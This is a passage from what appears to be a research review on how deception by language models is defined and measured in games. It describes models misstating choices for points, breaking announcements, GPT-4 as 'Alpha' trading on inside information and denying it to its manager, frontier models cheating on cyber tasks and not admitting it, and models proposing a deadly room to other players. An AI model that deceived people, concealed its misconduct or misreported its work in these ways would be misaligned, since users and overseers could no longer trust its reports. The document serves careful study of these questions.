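The model also played the sender in six scenarios based on Gneezy's game, three testing for harmful lies and three for truth-telling that helps the receiver. Its answers were the same with and without steering. Berg and Lulla conclude that exploitation and deception may depend on separate processes inside the model. They suggest that safety training may have protected it against lying more than against other antisocial behavior.

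Their validation checks make the game's result hard to interpret. In one check, they swapped the texts of the two messages, and the model changed its answer from 2 to 1, which shows that it read the messages and didn't just favor the number 2. In another, they swapped the payoffs of the two options, and the model kept recommending option B, although a sender who cared about the payoffs should have changed her recommendation.

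A sender that always recommends B, whatever the payoffs, is babbling. It lies when A is better for the receiver and tells the truth when B is, so the number of lies depends on how the experimenters arranged the options. If the model wasn't using the payoffs before steering, finding no change afterwards doesn't show that its honesty was robust.

The third check let the model explain its choice. It said that the outcome was better for itself, even in scenarios where both options gave the sender the same payoff. Berg and Lulla call this a zero-sum bias, because the model seemed to treat the receiver's loss as its own gain. Since the model recommended B under either arrangement, it more likely had a default answer and made up a reason for it than misread the payoffs and acted on the mistake. Someone who read only the explanation would have classified the recommendation as a selfish lie.

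Indirect evidence also suggests that the game was less sensitive than the questionnaire. When a prompt described the model as a deeply Machiavellian person who manipulates others, its average over the twelve questionnaire items rose to 4.83. The average couldn't have exceeded 4.33 if the two deception items had stayed at 1, so the prompt must have raised them. Yet the model's answers in the sender-receiver game didn't change under this prompt either. The null result for steering is therefore more convincing on the two questionnaire items than in the game, but two items are a narrow basis for a claim about deception in general.

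### When the hidden fact is the sender's own choice

A false message can also be about what the sender has done or will do. The sender's own act is then the state, so an experimenter can compare it directly with what the sender announced. Taylor and Bergen (2025) tested 18 models this way in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* "Unsolicited" means that the prompts never mentioned deception, although they did tell the model to earn as many points for itself as possible.

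The main game was Matching Pennies. The model secretly chooses A or B and writes any message to the other player, who then chooses A or B. If the choices match, the model gets 20 points and the other player gets none. If they differ, the other player gets the 20 points. Suppose the model has chosen A and the other player believes its message. If the model writes that it chose A, the other player picks B and the model gets nothing. If it writes "I've decided to choose B", the other player picks A and the model gets 20 points.

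Because the model chooses before it writes, a mismatch can't result from changing its choice later. It could still be an error, so Taylor and Bergen compared the same model's mismatches across several versions of the game. In one, all payoffs were zero. In another, the other player had already moved, so the message could no longer influence that player. A third was Stag Hunt, a cooperative game in which both players get their best payoff by making the same choice. If a model simply confused its options, it should do so about as often in these versions as in Matching Pennies.

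They ran each version 144 times per model and varied the order in which the prompt listed the options and outcomes. A person and GPT-4o mini each recorded which option, if any, a message claimed. The person didn't know which condition the message came from. A second person resolved most of the disagreements. Messages that named no option didn't count as mismatches, so withholding a choice wasn't deception by this measure.

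Eleven of the 18 models misstated their choice significantly more often in Matching Pennies than when all payoffs were zero. Eleven also did so more often when the message could still influence the other player. The published test statistics make it possible to work back to the rates of individual models. Four of the models that responded to both changes had the following rates, where the last column is for Matching Pennies with the added sentence "Remember that lying is morally wrong":

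| Model | Matching Pennies | All payoffs zero | Message too late to matter | With moral reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 22% | 3% | 3% | 9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 16% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 22% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28% | 3% | 3% | 10% |

For these models, the control conditions rule out confusion as the main explanation. They almost never misstated their choice when nothing depended on it.

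The rates are nevertheless far below what the incentive alone would produce, since a sender that cared only about points and expected to be believed would lie every time. If every message names an option, a share $q$ of the messages is false, and the receiver believes them all, the sender's average payoff is $20q$. With $q$ at 0.22, that is 4.4 points, less than the 10 it could expect if it sent no message and the receiver guessed.

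The highest rate for any model was about 50 percent. Taylor and Bergen note that an ideally rational sender facing an equally rational receiver would also lie half the time, though they say attributing this reasoning to a model would require much stronger evidence. A sender who babbled, writing "A" or "B" at random, would also reach 50 percent, but would not mislead a receiver who knew the messages were random. Taylor and Bergen instead assume a credulous receiver. No other player read the messages and responded, so the study measures only attempts to deceive.

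Stag Hunt gave less clear results. Only four models misstated their choice significantly more often in Matching Pennies than in Stag Hunt. Across all models, there were 244 Stag Hunt trials in which the model chose the safe option and then announced the cooperative one, and only 66 in which it did the opposite. Taylor and Bergen suggest that the models were protecting themselves in case the partner failed to cooperate. This explains why a model would choose the safe option but not why it would hide that choice, since the safe option's payoff doesn't depend on misleading anyone.

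The prompt also did not make clear what the other player knew about the game. When a follow-up test with Llama 3 70B stated this more explicitly, mismatches in Matching Pennies dropped significantly, even though the payoffs stayed the same.

### Promises the model never made

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues report a much higher rate, with nine models breaking public promises in 56.6 percent of cases. The study used six games with three to five players each. In Public Goods, for example, each player has five tokens and decides how many to put into a pool, which grows by half and is then divided equally. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, someone has to accept a small loss or everyone suffers a large one.

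But the researchers assigned the promises instead of letting the models make them, so that every model would face the same opportunities. In the prompt, they told the model that it had publicly announced a certain action, listed what the others had announced, and asked which action it would actually take. They argue that a model that breaks an assigned commitment would probably also break one it made itself.

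That inference is doubtful. A model that makes its own announcement can announce what it already intends to do, whereas the assigned announcements covered every possibility, including many that no sensible player would choose. In Public Goods, a player gets back at most half of each token it contributes, so contributing nothing always maximizes its own payoff. A model that contributes nothing regardless of the assigned announcement will "break its promise" whenever that announcement is from 1 to 5, which happens five times in six, or 83 percent of the time. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B broke their promises at exactly this rate.

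The same calculation works for the whole study. A player whose choice doesn't depend on its announcement will contradict it half the time when there are two actions and five-sixths of the time when there are six. Three of the games have two actions and three have six, so the average is 66.7 percent. GPT-5-mini's overall rate was also 66.7 percent in every group size, so the assigned announcement most likely had no influence on its choices.

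Rates well below or above this benchmark are more informative. Qwen3-30B broke only 29 percent of its announcements overall and none in Public Goods, perhaps because it treated them as binding or because it copied the number in the prompt. In the El Farol Bar game, where going out pays only if fewer than half of the players go, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-30B did the opposite of what they had announced in every three-player case. Half of these reversals lowered the model's own payoff. Neither honesty nor self-interest explains this pattern, which looks more like an error or a reaction to the wording.

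The design doesn't rule out a change of mind either, because the model sees the others' announcements before it acts. Suppose all players in the Volunteer's Dilemma have announced that they will volunteer. If the others do as they said, one player can withdraw and gain a dollar at nobody's expense. A person might well do so after a sincere announcement.

Shi and colleagues address error in part by asking each question five times and taking the most common answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer all five times in 93 percent of cases, but Qwen3-30B did so in only 22 percent. The vote removes some random variation, but it doesn't distinguish a consistent mistake from a strategy.

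They also had GPT-5.1 judge whether the models' reasoning in 20,428 of these deviations showed awareness of breaking a promise. For most models, most of the reasoning showed little or no such awareness, and some of it never mentioned the announcement. The researchers describe the main problem as models optimizing their payoffs without reflection, rather than deceiving deliberately. The models' unwritten reasoning could have been different, but this description fits well with the benchmark above.

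### Declared attacks in a sustainability game

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which agents make their own declarations. Each player manages its industry, its military power and its effect on a shared biosphere. If the biosphere runs out, everyone loses. A player may attack one neighbor per turn. If it has more military units than the neighbor, it wins and takes some of the neighbor's industry. For example, an attacker with five units against a defender with three is left with two and can take up to two units of industry.

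Players can declare whom they will attack before they act. They made some false declarations even without permission to lie, and did so more often when the prompt explicitly permitted lying. Most of the increase came from bluffing and diversion rather than backstabbing. Judging by these names, the additional lies mainly involved threats that players didn't carry out or attacks on someone other than the declared target, not attacks on players who had reason to feel safe.

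A false declaration could benefit the sender in several ways. A bluff might make a neighbor spend resources on defense, and a diversion might leave the real target unprepared. But the payoff depends on what the neighbors do over the following turns, so no payoff table shows whether a particular falsehood was profitable. Deception here means a mismatch between the sender's declaration and its actions, and the benefit to the sender is plausible but not measured.

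A mismatch could also mean that a player had changed its plans or lost track of them. Mismatches became more common when players had permission to lie, which is some evidence against this explanation, because permission shouldn't make players more forgetful. The additional false declarations are therefore more likely to be strategic than those made without permission. But a model might also make false declarations because permission to lie implies that they are a normal and expected part of the game.

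The word "gaslighting" in the paper's full title refers to a deception by the experimenters, separate from any false declarations among the players. The experimenters told all the agents that using green energy would regenerate the biosphere, although it only slowed the decline.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) shows that a model's choices can be unstable even when it isn't trying to deceive. When four small models played repeated two-player games without messages, they switched actions between consecutive rounds 63.8 percent of the time. In 591 of 600 games of Harmony between two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, both copies switched actions every round, even though one action in Harmony is better for a player whatever the other does.

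If such a model announced in one round what it would do in the next, it might constantly break its word without gaining anything. When the players could exchange a short message before each round, switching fell to 18.9 percent. Messages may therefore make a model's behavior more consistent, but some instability remains. Lorè and colleagues measured changes between rounds, not broken announcements, so their numbers don't show how many false declarations in the sustainability game came from instability. A better control would run the sustainability game with declarations no other player sees. If many were still false, those mismatches would have to come from something other than an attempt to mislead.

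### Gain, harm, wording and permission

The evidence that models respond to a possible gain is strongest in Matching Pennies. Several models send almost no false messages when all payoffs are removed or when the message comes too late to affect play. But both changes also remove the harm to the other player, since one player's gain is always the other's loss. Gneezy varied gain and harm independently, so he could separate their effects. None of the five language-model studies of deception reports how often models lie for a small gain compared with a large one when the harm is the same.

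Shi and colleagues found that models took a deviation that could benefit them in 72.9 percent of cases when it did not hurt the group, but in only 38.4 percent when it did. Much of this difference seems to come from the choice of games, although it resembles the restraint of Gneezy's senders.

In the Weakest Link game, each player earns three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice their own effort. Suppose a player has announced an effort of 5 and the lowest announcement among the others is 3. Dropping to 2 would raise the player's payoff from −1 to 2 but hurt the group. Dropping to 3 would raise it to 3 and hurt nobody. A purely selfish player would therefore choose 3, but the study would count that choice as passing up a chance to be selfish.

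Two of the games avoid this problem because every profitable deviation in them hurts the group. In Public Goods, the published tables imply that the models took about two-thirds of the opportunities to deviate profitably. In the Diner's Dilemma, where players split a restaurant bill and can order an expensive dish partly at the others' expense, they took about three-quarters. These rates are close to the 72.9 percent for harmless deviations, so there is little sign that harm to others made the models deviate less on average.

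Telling the models that lying is wrong significantly reduced false messages in eight of the 18 that Taylor and Bergen tested. It eliminated them in GPT-4 Turbo, but Llama 3 70B still lied fairly often. Matching Pennies tests this kind of appeal more directly than the continuous adviser game, where the information measure couldn't detect exaggeration.

Prompts that gave models permission to lie also made false declarations more common in the sustainability game. In Pham's study, the instruction to lie brought most models close to perfect success in steering Alex to Coco. Results under such an instruction show what a model can do when told to deceive, not what it tends to do on its own. Even a prompt that only tells a model to maximize its points encourages lying in these games, and no study here shows how often models would lie without any such goal.

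Better reasoning may also increase strategic lying. Taylor and Bergen measured how much more often each model lied in Matching Pennies than in each control, then correlated these differences with the models' scores on two reasoning tests. The correlations they report as significant were between 0.53 and 0.59. The reasoning versions of Qwen and Mistral models also lied more than the ordinary versions. However, these versions differ in more than their ability to reason, and larger Gemma 3 models didn't consistently lie more than smaller ones. Most of the 18 models were no longer state of the art by 2026, so their individual lying rates aren't reliable estimates for current systems.

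Much of the variation between the studies comes from what they count as deception and how they handle other explanations:

| Study | What counts | Could the sender have changed its mind? | Main check against error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pham | Recommending the restaurant that pays | Not about the facts | None in the baseline |
| Berg and Lulla | Giving the answer scored as a lie | Not about the facts | Swapped messages and payoffs |
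| Taylor and Bergen | Misstating a choice when this could pay | No | Versions where lying gains nothing |
| Shi and colleagues | Departing from an assigned announcement | Yes | Five samples per case |
| Bhandary and colleagues | Departing from a declared attack | Yes | Comparison with and without permission |

The rates therefore can't be ranked on a single scale. The 56.6 percent rate for broken promises in one study includes announcements that the model never chose, while the 22 percent rate for lies in Matching Pennies in another includes only false messages that the model wrote itself. The difference between the two rates doesn't show that breaking a promise is easier than lying in Matching Pennies.

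The measured rate of deception can depend on the definition used, even within a single data set. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the models departed from their announcements in about 57 percent of cases. Based on the tables, the rate falls to about 45 percent if deception must also benefit the sender, as it must for Skyrms and for Taylor and Bergen, and to about 16 percent if it must also hurt the group. If a message must mislead somebody to count as deception, the rate is zero, because no other player received the announcements.

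## Telling a misleading output from a deceptive mechanism in a language model

A language model may write a false message because the other player doesn't know the truth, but also because of random sampling, a mistake or an instruction in its prompt. Counting false messages doesn't distinguish these causes, so researchers try to separate them by changing the situation and checking whether the message changes too.

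### Words that already have a meaning

Skyrms, like Fallis and Lewis, works out what information a signal gives the receiver from how senders use it. This suits a robot's blue light, which has no other meaning. But a language model's words already have meanings, which the model learned from its training text, and human readers rely on those meanings however the model itself tends to use the words.

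Suppose a model manages investments and trades on inside information on three days in ten. Every evening a compliance officer asks whether it did so that day, and it always answers "No". If she knows it always says this, she still puts the probability that it did at 30 percent, and the answer doesn't mislead her. Sobel defines lying by the accepted meaning of a statement, so under his definition the model still lies on three evenings in ten. The same answers would mislead a new officer who believed them.

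A definition based on the receiver's probabilities must therefore specify what the receiver knows about the sender, as with the biased adviser's two clients. The problem doesn't arise for signals with no prior meaning, because receivers can learn what those signals indicate only from how senders use them.

The meanings words already have can also affect a model's behavior. In Lewis's game, nothing changes if the players swap their two signals. But *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes experiments in which a model's behavior depended heavily on whether it had to output "No" or "Yes" to conceal the same fact.

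### A definition that includes intention

In *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues (2023) adapted the traditional definition of deception to artificial agents. They define deception as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver doesn't hold. They use causal games, in which a diagram shows how each chance event, decision and payoff depends on the others, and define belief and intention by how an agent would respond if an experimenter fixed one of these variables.

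*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) applies the definition to a small war game. A sender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the sender knows which. The sender defends or retreats, and the target sees this and decides whether to attack. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak sender or sparing a strong one, and 0 otherwise. The sender gets 2 if the target doesn't attack. It gets another 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

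In equilibrium, the sender always defends, and the target attacks only if the sender retreats. A weak sender gets a payoff of 2 by defending. If it retreated, the target would attack and the sender would get 1.

On this account, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as it would after observing that the proposition is true, and would act differently after observing that it is false. The target doesn't attack a sender that defends. It would also hold back if it saw that the sender was strong, but would attack if it saw that the sender was weak. It therefore believes that the sender is strong, which is false when the sender is weak.

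The sender doesn't hold this belief, because it defends no matter what it observes. By the same test, it doesn't believe it is weak either. The definition only requires that the deceiver not hold the false belief, so it also covers a sender that ignores the truth.

The test for intention asks whether the sender would still have a reason for its behavior if the outcome were guaranteed. Roughly, an agent with strategy $\sigma$ intends an outcome if there is an alternative strategy $\sigma'$ such that

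$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \sigma] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid \sigma',\ \text{outcome guaranteed}]$$

where $U$ is the agent's payoff. Always defending earns the sender 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 on average. Retreating when weak would earn 2.8, but it would earn 3 if the target were certain not to attack. The sender would then have no reason to defend when weak, so it defends in order to prevent an attack. A weak sender that defends thus meets all the conditions for deception.

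A further condition excludes side effects. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give the example of a man who burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys a neighbor's car. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would have started the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

By Skyrms's definition, the weak sender doesn't deceive anyone. Both types defend, so the probability of a strong sender stays at 0.9, and no false state becomes more probable.

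A small change to the game reverses both verdicts. Suppose the sender is a simple machine that always defends when strong and defends half the time when weak. Seeing it defend raises the target's probability that it is strong from 0.9 to 0.9 / 0.95, or about 0.95. This misleads the target when the machine is weak, and the machine benefits because the target doesn't attack. But the machine would follow the same rule if nobody could attack it, so it doesn't intend to prevent an attack.

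| Weak sender's behavior | Probability of "strong" after defending | Skyrms | Ward and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defends, but would retreat if safe | 0.90 | Not deceptive | Deceptive |
| Defends half the time by a fixed rule | 0.95 | Deceptive | Not deceptive |

The disagreement in the second row is due to intention, but the one in the first row also depends on the baseline. Skyrms compares the target's probabilities with the prior, while the intention test compares the sender's strategy with an honest one. By Sobel's definition, the weak sender that always defends is also deceptive, because retreating would have made the target think it was weak.

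Functional definitions can also give different results depending on how benefit is measured. In *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) require that the receiver's belief differ from the sender's, that the receiver act rationally on it, and that the act benefit the sender. They don't require intention. A weak sender that always defends meets these conditions if we measure the benefit against retreating, but not if we measure it against sending no signal, because the target wouldn't have attacked anyway.

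Inferring beliefs from behavior can also mislead, because behavior depends on stakes as well as probabilities. If attacking a weak sender were worth 10 to the target instead of 1, the target would attack a sender that always defends, because 0.1 × 10 is more than 0.9. By this test, the target would believe that the sender was weak, even though it considered the sender 90 percent likely to be strong.

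Because the definition refers only to behavior, Sahbane and colleagues could use it during training to check each new strategy in every possible state and reject deceptive ones. Their program learned the best honest strategy in the war game and in a second game, where the sender usually gains from informing the target but occasionally gains more from misleading it. In the second game, the sender learned nothing under an alternative method that removed its influence on the target during training, because it could earn a payoff only by influencing the target. Checking every state is feasible in games this small but not for a language model.

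### Testing a language model's intentions

Ward and colleagues tried the intention test on GPT-4 by adding sentences to its prompts. When instructed to make the user say "banana", GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It did not hint if the user had already mentioned a banana, but still did if the user had mentioned an apple, as one would expect if GPT-4 intended to elicit that particular word.

Another case shows how the test can fail. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may instead have revealed what the instructions were for, or shifted the balance between helpfulness and avoiding harm.

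An experimenter can fix one variable in a causal game and leave the others alone. But in a prompt, a sentence meant to fix one outcome may also change what the model attends to or how it interprets the task. So a change in the model's answer is weaker evidence of intention than the same change would be in the war game.

### The coin-flip reporter

Shkolnikov's September 2026 preprint begins with a machine that has no purposes. One coin flip determines whether it trades on inside information, and another determines whether it admits this to the user. A quarter of the time, the machine trades and doesn't admit it. Anyone who classifies the machine by this behavior alone will call it deceptive. If each coin favored these outcomes nine times in ten, the rate would rise to 81 percent, even though the flips still wouldn't depend on each other or on the user.

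The example is a problem for studies that count deceptive-looking sequences, but less of a problem for Skyrms's definition, because a denial that depends only on a coin flip doesn't change the probability of a trade.

Shkolnikov defines deceit as misrepresenting what the system knows with the intent to mislead the recipient and achieve an objective, which may come from the system or from outside. He describes four mistakes that researchers can make when they infer deceit from an output:

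| Mistake | What the researcher wrongly assumes |
|---|---|
| Deferred commitment | A later report reveals a choice or reason that already existed |
| Selection misattribution | The model preferred the answer that it gave |
| Utility misattribution | The model preferred a false answer because misleading someone was useful |
| Emergence misattribution | The model came up with a deceptive strategy by itself |

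Selection misattribution is possible because a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one), and a separate rule then picks one, often partly at random. Shkolnikov uses "the model's preference" to mean the answer with the higher probability before this pick. He measured it in Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, two models whose weights are public, so researchers can run them and read the probabilities.

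### Choices that didn't exist and answers the model didn't prefer

In the guessing game, the model was given ten numbered options and told to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Some turns later, it was asked which one it had chosen. Its answers were spread over all ten options across runs, even though every run had exactly the same text up to that question. The model was therefore in the same state each time, and that state couldn't contain a different secret in each run.

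When the prompt instead stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models gave that option about 99.9 percent of the answer probability and correctly named the number listed beside it in all 160 cases. So they could keep a secret once one existed. This comparison also casts doubt on an earlier finding by Luo and colleagues, who repeatedly asked a model about its secret and took the changing answers as a sign that its beliefs were drifting. In Shkolnikov's experiment, the answers drifted when the prompt stated no secret and almost never when it stated one.

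A model that contradicts its "secret choice" may thus not be deceiving the other player. Having the model write its choice down where the other player can't see it solves this problem, because a later false statement then contradicts a recorded choice.

A model's explanations of its own behavior raise the same difficulty. Common Dreams' *'Caught Red-Handed'* (2026) reports on a British study of nearly 700 incidents in which users believed that an AI system had schemed against them. In one, a coding agent repeatedly claimed to have fixed a bug and made up data to support the claim. It later said it had been rushing so that the user would stop being angry. This might be true, but nothing shows that this reason caused the false claims.

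To study selection, Shkolnikov gave the models a 20-line equipment log and asked counting questions, such as whether more than four entries recorded something being taken offline. The models sometimes gave a false answer even though they had assigned the true one a higher probability. The sampling rule allowed the false answer in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, and about one in five answers in those cases was false. In the remaining cases, the rule discarded the less likely answer before the draw.

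Random sampling affects how we should read a single false message, but it matters less for comparisons. Most of the models that Taylor and Bergen tested misstated their choices more often when lying could increase their payoff than when all payoffs were zero. Sampling alone can't explain this difference, because both versions have the same randomness. The probability of a false message must have risen, even if the truthful answer usually remained more likely. Shkolnikov also relies on such changes in his stock-trading experiments.

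### The insider-trading simulation

Those experiments rebuild a well-known demonstration from 2023, in which Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had GPT-4 play "Alpha", an investment manager at a fictional company called WhiteStone. *An AI bot performed insider trading and deceived its users* (Hogg, 2023) describes a video of the demonstration that Apollo showed at the British government's AI summit that November.

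The user first tells Alpha that the company is struggling. Alpha then receives a tip about a surprise merger, with a warning that management wouldn't approve of trading on it. Alpha initially decides that a trade is too risky. After more messages about a looming downturn and how everyone is counting on Alpha, it reasons that the company's survival outweighs the risk and buys the stock. In a separate chat, it tells its manager, Amy, that it based the trade on market information and internal discussion. When she asks directly whether it had known about the merger, Alpha says it had not.

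The demonstration attracted attention because the prompt didn't tell the model to lie. Shkolnikov objects that the prompt did supply the role, the pressure and the goal, so the behavior doesn't show that the model developed a deceptive objective of its own. He points out that the rate of insider trading changed substantially with the instructions in the prompt. The researchers also sampled answers with considerable randomness and measured deception only in runs where the model had already traded. Once a model has written a misleading report, it continues from text that includes that report, which may make a later denial more likely.

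These objections are not equally strong. The tip and the trade were both on record, so the denial contradicted established facts rather than a secret that never existed. The point about the role and the goal is a convincing argument against an independent objective, but not against deceit, because Shkolnikov's own definition allows deceit to serve an objective that comes from outside.

Later studies have reused the trading scenario. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) built 149 prompts from it and examined models with sparse autoencoders, the tool Berg and Lulla used for steering. Some internal features clearly distinguished responses in this scenario. In a separate lying game, features labeled as deception failed to detect or prevent lies, so a feature's label is a poor guide to whether a model is deceiving.

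Newer systems still deny misconduct. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cyber tasks cheated, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. As with Alpha, we can't tell from a denial alone whether the model was concealing something from the tester or giving a false answer for another reason.

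### Whether the recipient already knows

Shkolnikov wrote the trade into the record himself, so that every run started from the same facts. Amy then asked a yes-or-no question about whether the model had received non-public information. He measured the preference for concealment as

$$q_D = \frac{P(D)}{P(D) + P(T)}$$

where $P(D)$ is the probability of the deceptive answer and $P(T)$ that of the truthful one.

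In one version of the prompt, Amy knew nothing about the trade's origin beyond the model's report. In another, she had already seen the tip and knew the model had received it. The model's answer did not affect the trade's gains in either version. A model that conceals the tip to mislead Amy should do so less when she already knows the truth.

Both models did. Shkolnikov asked some questions so that concealing the tip required a "No", for example whether non-public information had reached the model. Others required a "Yes", for example whether the merger had been unknown to the model until the public announcement. The table shows how much higher the preference for concealment was when Amy didn't know, in percentage points:

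| Answer that conceals the tip | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| "No" | 59 | 25 |
| "Yes" | 8 | 1 |
| Average | 33 | 13 |

What the recipient knows can therefore causally affect a model's preference for a false answer. This is the preprint's most direct evidence of something more than deceptive-looking output. The size of the effect depends heavily on which word is used to conceal the truth, whereas the two versions would be the same game if the signals were meaningless.

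The cause of the effect is less certain. The sentence saying that Amy knows about the tip also restates that the model received it, which is almost the true answer to her question. Repeating this fact might make the truthful answer more likely even if Amy's knowledge played no role. GPT-4's refusal to translate shows that an added sentence can also have unintended effects.

A follow-up experiment varied how complete Amy's own records were and whether she would read the report. The first run failed the checks on whether the models had understood the situation. In the revised version, the condition in which Amy had partial records didn't work as intended. Shkolnikov concludes that the follow-up doesn't establish that a change in Amy's beliefs is the explanation.

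He also tested whether the models were pursuing the goal that the prompt gave to Alpha. If they were, an instruction to maximize quarterly returns should increase concealment when concealment protects the gains and reduce it when concealment forfeits them. With positively framed questions, the instruction increased concealment by 12 points for Gemma and 9 for Qwen when concealment protected the gains, but also by 3 and 4 points when it forfeited them. This could mean that the instruction evoked a type of character rather than a goal. But the models also did poorly on questions about which answer would cost Alpha money, so they may instead have misunderstood the payoffs.

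### Where the strategy came from

The last experiment compared three prompts. The first gave only Alpha's role. The second added the goal of keeping the gains and a rule that naming a non-public source would forfeit them. The third also spelled out the tactic of presenting the trade as the result of public analysis and not mentioning where the information came from.

Adding the tactic raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, compared with giving only the goal and the rule. When the models reasoned in text first, they usually stated their answer before the measurement. When the text was cut off before they stated it, the tactic still added 36 points for Gemma and 29 for Qwen. Shkolnikov did not preregister this experiment and settled some analysis rules after collecting data.

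The result shows, unsurprisingly, that a goal isn't equivalent to an explicit instruction to conceal. As Shkolnikov acknowledges, it doesn't show that models can't work out a deceptive tactic for themselves. Comparing the role alone with the role plus a goal and a rule would test that better. Even if concealment rose when the goal and rule were added, the model might be reproducing a pattern from its training data. Since training shapes everything a model does, it is hard to imagine a result that would rule this out, and perhaps no model could meet a demand for strategies with no outside source.

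### Harm without a settled mechanism

People who act on false information suffer the same loss whatever produced the information. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) therefore define deception in *AI Deception* as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than telling the truth. They look for regular patterns of behavior and don't require an AI system to have beliefs or desires. They argue that debates about definitions will be little comfort if AI systems spread false beliefs and undermine trust.

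Shkolnikov accepts that such behavior is harmful, and notes that even old poker-playing programs harmed gamblers. He objects that the definition is too coarse to explain why a model behaves as it does. For instance, a model may repeat a popular misconception because it was common in the training text, not because it would mislead anyone.

Park and colleagues' definition depends on causes as well as behavior, because they focus on false beliefs that result from the system optimizing for something other than truth. This excludes the coin-flip reporter, but counting false statements can't establish what a system is optimizing for.

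The cause of a false answer also determines what would help. A more cautious sampling rule can prevent a false answer that the model ranks below another answer, but not one that it ranks first. Chen and colleagues recommend better data and training methods for models that make things up, and adversarial testing for models that deceive. Removing a goal from the prompt helps only if the goal was causing the behavior. If a model conceals facts mainly from people who don't already know them, it will look more honest than it is when the prompt reveals that the tester knows the answer.

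## Whether results from small games carry over to open-ended agents

An experiment with a small game can support three conclusions about language-model agents: that some condition can lead a model to deceive, that changing the condition changes how often the model deceives, or that the rate of deception in the game predicts the rate elsewhere.

One good example is enough to show that a condition can produce deception. Some models misstate their choice in Matching Pennies when a false message could benefit them, and almost never when it couldn't. Although the game is artificial, this shows that a possible gain can produce false messages, as long as error or role-play doesn't explain them. A finding that a condition raises or lowers deception carries over to a new setting only if the condition works the same way there. Predicting the rate of deception also requires everything else that affects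 the rate to be similar, or the differences to cancel out.

When a model never deceives in a game, the result is informative only if trying to deceive the receiver would have benefited the model, the model could have worked this out, and the measure would have detected the deception. For instance, the language models that played the biased adviser faced a decoder that subtracted their exaggeration, so their informative messages don't show what they would tell a client who believed them.

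### A small game with free conversation

In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) built a game with a simple payoff table but free conversation between players. Four language models each vote for one of four rooms. Three contain food, and the fourth is a "death room" that only one player, the informed agent, can identify. A player alone with food gets 2 points, two players who share get 1 each, and three or more get nothing. Anyone in the death room loses a point.

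Eight frontier models each played the informed agent 49 times. Every player was asked to maximize its score, and the informed agent was told that its knowledge was secret, but it was never told to deceive. By the researchers' definition, the informed agent deceived the others in 73 percent of games. The rates ranged from 6 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100 percent for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6.

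The definition is broad enough to include staying silent or endorsing a plan while another player heads for the death room, as Grok did in 69 percent of its games. Claude Opus 5 went further and proposed the death room to another player in 90 percent of its games.

In theory, concealment slightly raises the informed agent's expected payoff. If nobody enters the death room, at least two players must share food, so the best possible payoffs are 2, 2, 1 and 1, an average of 1.5. If one uninformed player enters the death room, each of the others can get 2. In practice, the informed agent was alone with food in 91 percent of games, and this varied little with how honest it was, probably because the others often didn't act on its warnings. Even when it named the death room, at least one player entered it in 81 percent of games, compared with 95 percent otherwise. Terra therefore lost almost nothing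 by being honest, and the game doesn't show whether it would have been honest if that had lowered its payoff.

In another version, Casey and colleagues told all the players that one of them knew which room was the death room, but didn't say who. Deception became much rarer in six of the eight models. It fell from 90 percent to zero in GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100 to 18 percent in Claude Opus 5. The other players now heeded honest warnings, and somebody entered the death room in only one of 229 games with an honest informed agent. When nobody entered it, some players had to share food, so honesty put the informed agent's second point at risk. Sol and Terra named the death room every time despite this risk, which is better evidence of honesty than Terra's behavior in the original version.

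False statements, however, seem to have become more common. The category for false statements about a room's safety or the agent's own knowledge contained one of 392 games in the original version and 42 of 392 in the new one. In 39 of those 42, the informed agent denied having the information. Each game gets only one category, so other categories may also include games with false statements. Still, the same change apparently reduced deception if silence counts as deception, but increased it if only false statements count. A claim that some condition reduces deception therefore needs to specify which kind before anyone applies it to other settings.

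The cause of the change is also uncertain. The announcement may have affected the informed agent directly, or it may have led the other players to ask who knew. Casey and colleagues suspect that the questions mattered most. They could test this by making the announcement only to the informed agent or only to the others.

Raising the stated harm had little effect on how often most models deceived. When the prompt told the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal, only Claude Opus 5 deceived substantially less, with its rate falling from 100 percent to 76 percent. Gneezy's human senders, however, lied less when a lie did more harm. The models may have been less sensitive to harm, or may have reasoned that no one would actually die because it was a game.

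### Goals, language and length

Most games that researchers use to study deception lack six features of an agent's ordinary work: goals it must infer, free-form language, long interactions, uncertainty about detection, receivers who can check what they hear, and tasks it doesn't recognize as a test or a textbook game.

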